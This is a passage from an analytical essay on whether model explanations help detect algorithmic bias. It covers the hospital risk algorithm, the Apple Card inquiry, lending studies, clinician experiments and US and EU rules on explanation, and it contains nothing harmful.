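Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share, and the model still found many of the most expensive patients. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

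Doctors had done little to correct the fault. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that chose randomly among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the figure to 26.9 percent.

### What a list of inputs would have shown

An accurate list of the algorithm's most important inputs would probably have included past costs, diagnoses and medications, which all seem relevant to future needs. Race would have had no attribution. Comparing attributions by group exposed the postcode gap at the invented lender, but it would probably not have helped here. Black patients ranked slightly higher on average than white patients, at the 52nd percentile compared with the 50th, so their scores showed no shortfall to trace.

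But an auditor who saw past costs near the top of the list might have asked whether spending was a good guide to need. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, found that removing such inputs can help even if the label stays the same. Using a synthetic version of the hospital data, they trained one model to predict cost from 150 inputs and another to predict it from 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. For every programme size they tested, the smaller model identified more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also enrolled more Black patients.

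They also prove when an input does more harm than good. Let *Y* be the outcome that matters, *Y*′ the label, *Z* the input in question and *X* the other inputs. If the model's prediction is linear in *Z*, leaving *Z* out never increases the average squared error in predicting *Y*, and normally reduces it, when

sign Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*) = −sign Cov(*Y*′, *Z* | *X*).

Adding an input *Z* to a model that already uses *X* can worsen its predictions of the true outcome. This can happen when, among people with the same *X*, higher values of *Z* go with higher values of the label but lower values of the true outcome, or the reverse. Suppose a court uses arrests to measure crime, and two defendants have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That defendant probably committed fewer offences to build up the same record, and so may be less likely to offend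 again but more likely to be arrested again. Including the neighbourhood then improves predictions of arrest and worsens predictions of crime. If the label's errors were random and unrelated to the inputs, extra inputs would generally help.

An explanation can show that a model relies on neighbourhood, but not whether this makes its predictions of crime worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied this problem using 25,918 felony cases. They had real data on later arrests but had to simulate offending, because many crimes never enter official records. Including neighbourhood improved predictions of crime under some assumptions about how the two are related and worsened them under others. The models were the same under every assumption, so any explanation of them would have been the same.

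### The Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the new Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally own property jointly. He said customer service could not explain the difference, and he blamed sex discrimination by an opaque algorithm. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Within days, the card's issuer, Goldman Sachs, raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

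The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) reports no evidence of intentional discrimination or disparate impact. Investigators interviewed complainants, read several thousand pages of records and ran a regression analysis on nearly 400,000 applications from New York. They found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The bank could also give lawful reasons for its decision on each person who complained to the department, such as credit score, debts or missed payments. Many couples assumed that sharing finances entitled them to equal terms, but their credit histories differed, sometimes because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

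The department was more critical of the bank's transparency. The law required lenders to explain refusals but not low credit limits, and the bank initially made customers wait six months before they could appeal. American Banker's *Goldman didn’t discriminate with Apple Card, N.Y. regulator says* quotes the department's view that "a perceived lack of transparency undermined consumer trust". The bank had explanations that might have answered the complaints but had not given them to customers.

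Those explanations would not have settled whether the model was fair to women, and neither did the regression. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) describes a general weakness of such audits. If a model does not use sex, a man and a woman with identical inputs get identical scores, so an audit that adjusts for every input will find no effect of sex. But the model may still overestimate women's risk. To check this, an auditor needs to know how well men and women repaid, and the department's account describes no such comparison. The department's data covered applications from only about the first three months of the card.

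The New York State Department of Financial Services warned that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate past discrimination. For example, payday lenders, who make small, expensive short-term loans, often don't report repayments, but unpaid loans often appear on credit records. People who have to rely on these lenders can therefore hurt their credit scores by defaulting but not improve them by repaying.

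### When ignoring race or sex leads to errors

Coots and colleagues analyzed repayment records for 79,251 personal loans that an online lending platform made in 2019. They argue that if a lender prices risk accurately, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. Loans to women returned 9.1 percent a year and loans to men 8.3 percent. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 percent, while loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3 and 8.8 percent. This suggests that the lender charged women too much for their level of risk and Black borrowers too little. The researchers considered whether the lender wanted higher returns from riskier groups, or whether some groups shopped around more, but neither explained the gaps.

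The lender withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained their own model on the same inputs, without race or gender. This model overestimated the risk of default for women and underestimated it for Black borrowers. Adding race and gender, which the platform had estimated mainly from names, corrected both errors. Under the corrected model, approval rates would rise by 1.5 percentage points for women and fall by 3 points for Black applicants, and Black borrowers' average interest rate would rise by 0.8 points. US law forbids lenders to use a model that uses race and gender in this way.

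Ignoring gender therefore harmed women at this lender, while ignoring race benefited Black borrowers. Ovchinnikov (2022) likewise concludes in *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending* that collecting protected attributes may reduce discrimination and increase profits. According to INSEAD Knowledge's article on the same research, Canada and EU countries let lenders collect data on gender but not use it in models for individual decisions. Lenders there could at least use the data to check whether their models overestimate women's risk.

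Explanations can lead auditors to the wrong repair in such cases. An attribution would show that the corrected model used gender, and an auditor might treat this as a fault even though using gender removed an overcharge. Deck and colleagues cite researchers who suspect that explanation methods can at best reduce bias by producing "colourblind" models, which ignore protected attributes.

The size of a disparity does not determine the just remedy either. Someone who thinks that people of equal risk should pay equal prices might favour the corrected model, even though it would make credit scarcer and more expensive for Black applicants. Someone else might object that repayment itself reflects past unfairness. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of a disabled person who struggles to repay a loan because employers discriminate. If the lender's model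 is accurate, that disadvantage will also lead to a refusal or a higher price. Repayment data cannot determine whether the lender, the state or nobody should cover the cost, because that is a moral and political question.

### Faults in the system and in society

*From Explaining to Diagnosing* (Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, 2025) proposes a framework for deciding who should act on a bias that an explanation reveals. It draws on the philosopher Nancy Fraser, who distinguishes between recognition and redistribution as dimensions of justice. Recognition concerns respect for people's identities, which stereotyping violates, while redistribution concerns how society distributes material resources.

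They link recognition to what they call socio-technical bias, in which social inequality distorts the data so that the data no longer represent what developers meant to measure. In this case, developers can correct the system, and the people affected may have a legal claim. They link redistribution to societal bias, in which the data accurately describe an unjust situation. Correcting the model cannot remove that injustice, so the response has to be political or economic.

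In one example invented by Fahimi and colleagues, a hiring model marks an applicant down for attending an all-female college because most of the résumés in its training data came from men. They classify this as socio-technical bias, which the company could correct by balancing the data. In the other example, a bank refuses an applicant partly for not having a property loan. Women own less property because of past discrimination, but the bank may lawfully use this input, and they regard it as an accurate sign of financial reliability, so they classify the bias as societal. The explanation mentions only the property loan, so a reader must already know that it can act as a proxy for gender.

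The Apple Card complaints from couples with only one name on the mortgage closely resemble the second example. However, the results from the lending platform are a reason not to assume that such a bias is purely societal. An input can reflect a real inequality and still lead a model to overestimate women's risk. To check for this, a bank would have to compare predicted with actual repayment for each gender.

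The classification also depends on the purpose of the model. The hospital algorithm's bias is socio-technical if its scores are meant to measure need, because the cost of care is a distorted measure of need. The same scores are accurate as a forecast of spending, much as the unedited pneumonia model would have suited an insurer. Fahimi and colleagues accept that the line is hard to draw, since résumés that come mostly from men could also count as an accurate picture of an unequal labour market. Another weakness is that the framework starts with the question of whether an explanation reveals reliance on an identity or a proxy for one. Someone who examined the hospital algorithm's inputs might well have answered no and never considered the label.

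Even an accurate prediction leaves open how an institution should use it. Fahimi and colleagues describe a model that Austria's public employment service designed to predict job seekers' chances of finding work. The model lowered the scores of women, people with caring responsibilities and citizens of non-European countries. People with medium chances received support, while those with the lowest chances did not. If the predictions were accurate, the service could instead have used them to give extra help to the people with the worst prospects.

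### Causes that outcome statistics miss

Defenders of explanation can reply that outcome statistics reveal a disparity but not its cause. Obermeyer and colleagues make a similar point about outside audits, which can document a disparity but usually leave researchers guessing why it exists. They could trace the hospital algorithm's fault to its label because they knew what its developers had trained it to predict, and this led directly to a repair. Their success is a strong argument for giving auditors information about how developers built a model, but a weaker one for feature attribution, which the researchers did not need.

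Ferrara proposes using attributions to test for unequal treatment. A second model, the Equal Treatment Inspector, is trained to predict each person's group from the Shapley values for the decision model's outputs. If it does better than chance, the decision model makes its decisions differently for the two groups, even if their approval rates are equal.

But a difference in reasons can be legitimate. In the hospital data, 22 percent of Black patients and 8 percent of white patients had uncomplicated diabetes. A model that correctly treated diabetes as a sign of need would produce different attributions for the two groups, and the inspector would probably flag it. An auditor would learn from the flag which inputs to examine but would still have to judge whether the difference was justified.

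Some causes also lie outside the inputs. Coots and colleagues had every input the lending platform used but could not establish why a model that ignored race and gender misjudged risk. They suggest that groups may differ in how much help they can get from family and friends in a financial crisis, a difference the inputs may not capture.

### What each kind of evidence establishes

Paired-input tests, such as those with matched résumés and loan applications, give direct evidence that a detail affects the decision. Kusner and Loftus warn that these tests can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name. The hospital algorithm had no race input that such a test could change. The table compares what paired-input tests and other kinds of evidence would have revealed about the algorithm.

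| Evidence | What it can establish | Result for the hospital algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates, and accuracy in predicting the label | Whether decisions or errors differ between groups | No apparent disadvantage for Black patients |
| Paired-input tests | Whether changing a detail changes the score | No effect of race, which was not an input |
| Explanations | Which inputs produced the score | Probably past costs, diagnoses and medications |
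| Knowledge of the label | What the score measures | Cost instead of need |
| Separate data on the outcome that matters | Whether equal scores mean equal need | Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions at the enrolment threshold |

Knowing the label would have given an auditor reason to suspect the algorithm, but measuring the harm from the label required the health records. An auditor should therefore ask early what the developers trained a model to predict, and look for an independent measure of what the institution cares about. Hospitals often have such a measure in their medical records, but courts and lenders usually lack a complete one.

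## Whether explanations help clinicians and other decision-makers catch bias

Hospitals, courts and employers often guard against a biased model by leaving the final decision to a person. For an explanation to help that person, it must first reveal the fault. The person must then notice it, correctly judge it to be a fault, and overrule the model where it is wrong while still following it where it is right. If each of these four steps independently succeeded 80 percent of the time, all four would succeed only 41 percent of the time. An attribution that hides the model's use of a proxy fails at the first step, but experiments with doctors, radiologists and volunteers suggest that the later steps often fail even when the explanation makes the fault visible.

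### Doctors with a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. In an online survey, each participant reviewed the symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays of nine patients with acute respiratory failure. The participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused each patient's condition.

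The participants assessed the first two patients without help. The next six came with a model's predictions, three from a sound model and three from a deliberately biased one, according to Miliard in *JAMA research*. The researchers randomly chose 226 participants to also see explanations, which were heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. The other 231 saw only the predictions. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a model trained to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted low bone density, which is a sign of age and irrelevant to the diagnosis.

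Without help, the participants' judgements were 73 percent accurate. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points.

| | Predictions only | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered participants' diagnostic accuracy much more than the sound model raised it, and the heatmaps recovered only about a fifth of the loss. According to The Hospitalist, when participants saw no heatmaps, most of the loss came from diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have. Jabbour told the publication that the team had made the heatmaps obviously wrong and expected participants to notice.

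We cannot tell from the accuracy figures which step failed. Some participants may have ignored the heatmap, and others may have seen the highlighted bones without realising that the model was using them to estimate age. No real patients were at risk in the survey, and its participants were also younger than average. The survey measured overall accuracy, so it does not show how much such a model would widen a gap between groups of patients.

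Experience only partly protects against a model's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, which probably encouraged the radiologists to trust the rest.

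### More overrides, but no better ones

*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) examined what people do when an explanation makes them suspicious. The researchers asked 600 members of the public to read 14 short online biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher, a judgement similar to those recruiters make when they search for candidates online. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

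The researchers trained one model only on words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and another only on words that predict gender, including pronouns, "husband" and "dance". They then chose biographies for which both models made the same recommendation. Six of the 14 recommendations were wrong, and all six followed stereotypes. The models labelled three women who were professors as teachers, and three men who were teachers as professors. One group of participants saw only the recommendations. The other two groups also saw highlighted words, one from the job-related model and the other from the gendered model.

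Neither explanation significantly changed accuracy, which was 59.5 percent without highlighting, 56.9 percent with job-related words highlighted and 58.0 percent with gendered words highlighted. A participant who followed every recommendation would have scored 57 percent. But the explanations strongly affected how fair the model seemed. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated its fairness 3.5 when they saw job-related words and 2.5 when they saw gendered ones. Those who gave the lowest ratings overrode 52 percent of recommendations, compared with 31 percent among those who gave the highest.

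Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that people who saw gendered words were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation than those who saw job-related words, but their overrides were no more accurate. As distrust increased, people corrected more of the model's mistakes but also rejected more of its correct recommendations, at about the same rate.

The overrides did change how errors were split between women and men. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3 percent of women professors for teachers but only 21.9 percent of men professors, a gap of about 19 points. Explanations featuring gendered words halved the gap to 9.7 points, because participants classified more women as professors and more men as teachers, whether or not this was correct. Explanations featuring job-related words widened the gap.

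The gendered explanations made decisions fairer by the standard of equal error rates. But this depended on the researchers' choice of biographies, in which every error followed a stereotype. If the model had favoured women, the same distrust could have increased the gap. The result for job-related words is more worrying, because those participants saw the same biased recommendations and considered the model fairer. A lender's explanation that lists only respectable-looking inputs could reassure a loan officer in the same way, even if one of them is a proxy for race.

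People's reactions also depend on their moral views. *Explaining Models* (2019) compared several kinds of explanation for predictions that used race. Explanations that described how changing an input would change the prediction were the most effective at exposing that input's unequal effect, but they worked only for people who already considered it unfair to use that input. Two reviewers who understand the same explanation equally well may therefore disagree about whether it reveals a fault.

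### Telling people how biased the model is

An interface can show people a model's bias directly instead of leaving them to infer it from highlighted words. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans without legal training to grant or deny parole to people whose profiles came from the COMPAS data. The researchers altered the data so that race and sex were unrelated to criminal history or reoffending. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed bias against Black or white candidates. The recommendations were right half the time, and the researchers generated the charts at random.

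For each participant, the researchers calculated the absolute difference in accuracy between decisions about Black and white candidates. The average gap fell from 26.6 points for people deciding alone to 11.1 points with the charts, and the team concluded that the charts made decisions fairer. However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and small samples produce large gaps by chance. An unbiased person who judges four candidates of each race might easily get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 points.

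For an unbiased person who is right with probability *p* and judges *n* candidates of each race, the expected gap is roughly

√(4*p*(1 − *p*) / π*n*).

Average accuracy in the study was about 60 percent in all three conditions. Setting *p* to 0.6 gives the last column of the table.

| Condition | Decisions | Observed racial gap | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 points | 28 points |
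| With recommendations | 16 | 16.7 points | 20 points |
| With recommendations and charts | 32 | 11.1 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues report finding no significant effect of the unequal numbers in a simulation they ran beforehand. But the observed gaps follow the chance figures so closely that the study provides little evidence that the charts reduced bias. The charts did not significantly reduce how often participants agreed with the AI, and they made the system harder for participants to use. Participants correctly identified the amount of bias in a chart only 65 percent of the time and its direction 60 percent of the time, which means many did not understand even a direct statement of bias.

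### Following biased recommendations in hiring

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied how readily people adopt a model's racial preferences when nobody explains them. The 528 participants screened applicants for 16 occupations. For each job, they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Without AI, or with recommendations that treated the groups equally, they chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants did too in up to 90 percent of cases.

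People followed the AI's recommendations whether they matched or contradicted common stereotypes, so they were not simply using the AI to justify their own prejudices. The recommendations influenced even some participants who thought them poor or unimportant. First taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status made participants up to 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job.

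Evidence from a working recruitment platform is more favourable to human judgement. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared recruiters who searched a database of CVs themselves with automatic matching and a combination of the two. The recruiters' own lists were fairer by gender than the automatic ones, and more human deliberation was associated with fairer results. These recruiters could search for candidates before seeing a model's suggestions, whereas Wilson and colleagues showed participants the suggestions alongside the résumés. This might explain the different results, but the studies also differ in the participants' experience and in whether they measured race or gender.

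Employers could also warn reviewers that the AI can make errors. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes three experiments in which people classified tissue samples for a fictitious disease with help from a biased AI. It concludes that warnings reduce how much of the bias people absorb. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, however, the warning made little difference to people who saw attribution maps. A general warning can make people more careful, but it does not identify which recommendation is wrong.

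### Explanations written by language models

A language model can give a doctor a written argument to check instead of a heatmap. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

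Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors recognise the model's errors. This seems to conflict with the JAMA study, where explanations hardly helped.

But part of the benefit came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 percent when it gave a single diagnosis. A regression that adjusted for this difference still showed a benefit from the reasoning. However, when the researchers considered only cases in which GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the reasoning had no significant effect.

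Step-by-step reasoning did not make the radiologists better at rejecting wrong advice than a single diagnosis did. When both the diagnosis and the accompanying text were wrong, they followed the advice in 30.4 percent of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 30.6 percent with a single diagnosis. They did much worse with the ranked list, following its first suggestion in 80 percent of such cases. Seeing five options may have discouraged them from considering other diagnoses.

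The experiment did not test demographic bias, which would be harder to catch. A radiologist can check a mistaken claim about a scan against the scan. If a patient's race influenced the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it, as Ahsan and Wallace found in clinical models, the radiologist has no such claim to check.

### The case against explanations at the bedside

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, that explanations of individual predictions offer clinicians false reassurance. Their main example is a heatmap for a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. The map may highlight the correct part of the lung without showing whether the model relied on the cloudiness that indicates pneumonia, the outline of the heart, or a meaningless texture in the image. Doctors tend to assume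 that the model relied on the same feature they would have, so a plausible map can increase their trust in a prediction they shouldn't trust.

Like Rudin, they add that post hoc explanations can be wrong, which gives the doctor a second uncertain output to judge. They recommend that hospitals rely instead on thorough validation, which means testing a model on different populations, including patients from places other than where it was developed. London similarly argues that reliability matters more than understanding in medicine.

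One reply is that withholding explanations could make doctors defer even more. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes a widespread concern that clinicians treat AI, especially opaque AI, as an authority and may even reverse a correct decision because of it. The JAMA study supports this reply only weakly, since participants who saw the biased model's predictions without heatmaps did just 2.2 points worse than those who also saw heatmaps.

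Another reply is that heatmaps explain poorly and other methods may work better. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found mixed results for attribution methods such as heatmaps but consistently positive results for methods that use examples. These include showing doctors similar past cases, or counterfactual images, which show how an image would have to change to alter the prediction. The reviewers suggest that such methods work because doctors have to compare alternatives. In one study of 16 readers, seeing similar cases improved accuracy. In the study the reviewers consider strongest, with 118 participants, counterfactual images did better than heatmaps on measures such as trust and satisfaction. Higher trust is not an advantage when the model is biased, so these results don't yet show that examples help doctors catch bias.

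The asthma case is a better argument for interpretability, because a readable rule revealed a danger that accuracy tests had missed. Validation can also miss a fault if nobody reports results for the affected group. But developers and their medical advisers discovered the asthma pattern before any hospital used the model, and their success does not show that a doctor treating one patient would have discovered it.

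### Different explanations for developers and doctors

Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help developers find faults and audit models. A developer is better placed to do this than a doctor on the ward. With the biased pneumonia model, the doctor sees one heatmap for one 84-year-old and must decide how to treat that patient. The developer can look across thousands of patients and notice that predictions jump at 80. They can then test whether the model is relying on age by comparing patients with similar X-rays but different ages, and repair the model for everyone. A developer who raises a false alarm loses an afternoon, whereas a doctor who wrongly overrides the model may harm a patient.

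Deck and colleagues ask people who claim that explanations improve fairness to specify the method, the kind of fairness, how the method achieves it and who benefits. A heatmap that helps an engineer find a fault in training data may be useless or misleading to a doctor. The doctor probably needs to know how often the model is wrong for patients like the one being treated, which groups the tests left out, and when not to use the model. Jabbour recommends that researchers validate models carefully to find bias before hospitals deploy them.

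### What US software makers must disclose

American law partly relies on doctors' ability to check a model's reasoning. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as medical devices. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that makes recommendations to health professionals if, among other conditions, it lets them independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so the FDA would still have authority over a commercial version of the chest X-ray model.

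The FDA's 2022 guidance recommends that makers who want the exemption describe the software's logic, underlying data and validation results in plain language. In January 2026 the agency issued revised guidance that relaxed its approach to some software, including products that offer a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The agency could not remove the condition about independent review because it is part of the statute. Experiments in which doctors followed faulty advice despite explanations count against the assumption behind this condition, that doctors who can review a recommendation can detect its errors.

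A separate rule concerns the electronic record systems that most US hospitals use. The federal health department's technology office finalised it in December 2023, and its main requirements for predictive tools took effect in January 2025. Companies that supply such tools with certified record systems had to give users access to 31 items of information about each tool. These include what the tool outputs, whether race or sex is among its inputs, how well the training data represent different patients, how the developer tested for fairness, and how the tool performed in external validation.

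These items are closer to what Ghassemi and colleagues recommend than to an explanation of each prediction. Knowing what value a tool produces could also help a hospital spot label bias. The rule required disclosure of the developer's fairness testing but did not set a level of fairness that the tool had to reach.

In December 2025 the same office proposed removing these disclosure requirements, often called model cards, as part of a wider deregulation programme. Hospitals that wanted the information would then have to negotiate for it or test the tool on their own patients. Large teaching hospitals may have the staff and records to do that, but small rural hospitals often do not, and their patients are more likely to differ from those in the training data.

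## Reasons given to the person who is refused

A doctor can overrule a model they distrust, but a refused loan applicant cannot overrule the lender and learns of the decision only after it is made. An explanation might still help the applicant see what to change before reapplying, or provide grounds for contesting the refusal. Laws in Europe and the United States require lenders to explain their decisions to some extent, and philosophers disagree about whether people have a moral right to an explanation.

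### The moral case

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) defends such a right. On this account, a right limits what decision-makers may do. To defend one, we must show that it protects an important, widely shared interest that is under threat, that no alternative would protect that interest better, and that everyone affected could reasonably accept the burden.

People have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which requires knowing an institution's rules. They need this knowledge to plan, for example by paying off debts before applying for a mortgage, to hold the institution to account for mistakes and unfairness, and to have a say in what the rules should be. This matters most in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid. Washington, D.C., used a model called IMPACT to score teachers and help decide whom to fire. The teachers could find nobody to explain the scores,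 so they could not work towards better ones or show that the existing ones were wrong.

Vredenburgh argues that planning and accountability call for different explanations. To plan, people need to know the rules and what generally causes the outcomes the rules reward, such as what helps borrowers repay. To hold an institution to account, they need to know which rule it applied and why it considers that rule appropriate. For example, some employers check applicants' credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness. A rejected applicant who knows why the employer checked can object that credit scores are poor evidence of trustworthiness, but one who knows only that the score counted may not see what to object to.

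Neither kind of explanation has to describe how the model handled one person's file. For example, the Australian government used a program to find people it had overpaid in welfare benefits. The program spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so it wrongly assumed that seasonal workers had earned money in weeks when they claimed benefits. Once campaigners publicised this method, people could show that their debt notices were mistaken.

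### Objections to the right

One objection is that people need evidence of wrongdoing more than they need explanations. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs in the United States in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with only the test score as evidence. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants have no lawyer in the family and would not have recognised the score as evidence. That reply supports expert help at least as strongly as it supports explanations, so Vredenburgh argues that institutions should also provide free experts and advocates.

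A second objection is about cost. An explanation that most people can follow may leave out what they need, while a detailed one tailored to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions describe their rules in general terms and let experts help people apply them. Applicants in Indiana lost this kind of help when the state automated its welfare system. They received notices that cited a "failure to cooperate", and they no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing.

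A simplified description of a complex model may also be wrong, as Rudin warns, and could mislead people into thinking they understand the model. Vredenburgh accepts that some models are hard to summarize accurately. When the stakes are high and an institution imposes harms or distributes things people are entitled to, the right to explanation would rule out opaque procedures that keep people from learning how to meet the rules. This restriction comes close to Rudin's proposed ban on opaque models. When the institution distributes benefits, rougher explanations may be enough.

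Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject most versions of the right. They argue that an explanation is usually unnecessary, impossible to obtain, or a worse way to secure what matters than some alternative. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable decisions in social and scientific policy. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision about one person, but consider such cases too rare to support a right.

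An audit can protect applicants from a discriminatory model even if none of them receives an explanation, which supports Karlan and Kugelberg. But an audit that compares groups will not reveal that a lender has confused two people with the same name. Errors in individual records may not be rare, since staff can easily mistype an entry on a form as long as the one for COMPAS. Many of these mistakes, though, would not change the decision.

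### The smallest change that would reverse a decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018), in *Counterfactual explanations without opening the black box*, proposed telling people what would have produced a different decision. Let *x* be the applicant's record, *x*′ an altered version of it, *f* the lender's model and *d* a measure of the distance between two records. The explanation is the altered record that solves

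minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) = approve.

A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant what would have changed the decision, for example, "We would have approved you if your income had been $50,000." The lender can produce one even for an opaque model, because it only has to run the model on altered records. Unlike a feature attribution, the explanation is a checkable statement about the decision.

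Suppose a lender subtracts twice an applicant's debt from their income, both in thousands of dollars, and approves anyone who scores at least 20. An applicant with an income of $40,000 and debts of $15,000 scores 40 − 30, or 10, and is refused. They would be approved if their income rose to $50,000 or their debts fell to $10,000, with the other figure unchanged.

| Change | Size in dollars | Size relative to typical variation |
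|---|---|---|
| Raise income to $50,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 |
| Cut debt to $10,000 | 5,000 | 1.0 |

Both answers are correct, and which is "nearest" depends on *d*. If the lender adds up the changes in dollars, cutting the debt is the smaller change. Dollars are a poor common measure when incomes vary much more than debts, so developers often divide each change by how much that input typically varies. If incomes typically vary by $20,000 and debts by $5,000, raising income becomes the smaller change.

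The choice of *d* matters because people's circumstances differ. A nurse on a fixed pay scale may be able to pay off $5,000 over two years but have no way of earning another $10,000. A self-employed decorator with no savings might find extra work more easily. A lender that reports only the nearest answer may give one of them useless advice when a workable alternative exists. Whoever sets *d* can also steer applicants by deciding which facts about the model they hear. Offering several different answers would help with both problems.

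Some advice is impossible to follow, because nobody can become younger or undo a default from last year. Researchers define recourse as a person's ability to reverse a decision through changes within their control, and they usually require *x*′ to be a record the applicant could actually reach. A programmer can easily hold an applicant's age constant, but allowing for changes that affect each other is much harder. Suppose the lender also awards two points for each year in the current job and sets the pass mark at 28. After four years in the job, the applicant scores 18, so a raise of $10,000 would again be enough. But moving to a new job that pays $10,000 more would add 10 points for income and lose 8 for length of employment, leaving the applicant 8 points short.

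Advice can also go out of date. Someone who spends two years paying off debt may find that the lender has retrained its model or raised the pass mark. The advice was true of the old model, but the applicant probably understood it as a promise about the next application. A lender could honour its advice for a fixed period, but it would risk relying on advice that was no longer a good guide to repayment.

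Vredenburgh's deeper reservation is that a counterfactual describes the model, whereas planning requires knowing what causes the outcome. If a model favours people who apply from an expensive phone, an applicant could borrow one and be approved without becoming any better able to repay. Lenders then have a reason to keep such counterfactuals secret. Advice about what helps people repay avoids this problem, and following it benefits both applicant and lender. But an applicant who follows it may still be refused if the model bases its decision on other factors, so the applicant also needs to know the lender's rule.

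### European law

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes a long dispute over whether this amounts to a right to explanation. The provision refers to Article 22, which covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A lender could therefore argue that its staff made the final decision, and a credit agency could argue that it had only supplied a number.

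The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) largely closed this gap in December 2023, in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21). A German bank had refused a loan to a customer with a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA, which then declined to tell her how it had weighed her data. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the agency would have the information but no duty to share it, and the bank would usually not have it.

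The court then had to decide how much an agency must explain. In Austria, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good, so she had good reason to suspect a mistake. According to the Maltese data protection authority, the IDPC, she won before the Austrian authorities, but the court responsible for enforcing the decision did not know what the company had to do in practice.

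The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025) gives people the right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let the person understand which of their data the company used and how. A complex formula is not enough. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is in effect a counterfactual explanation, but the court did not say which change a company should report when several are valid.

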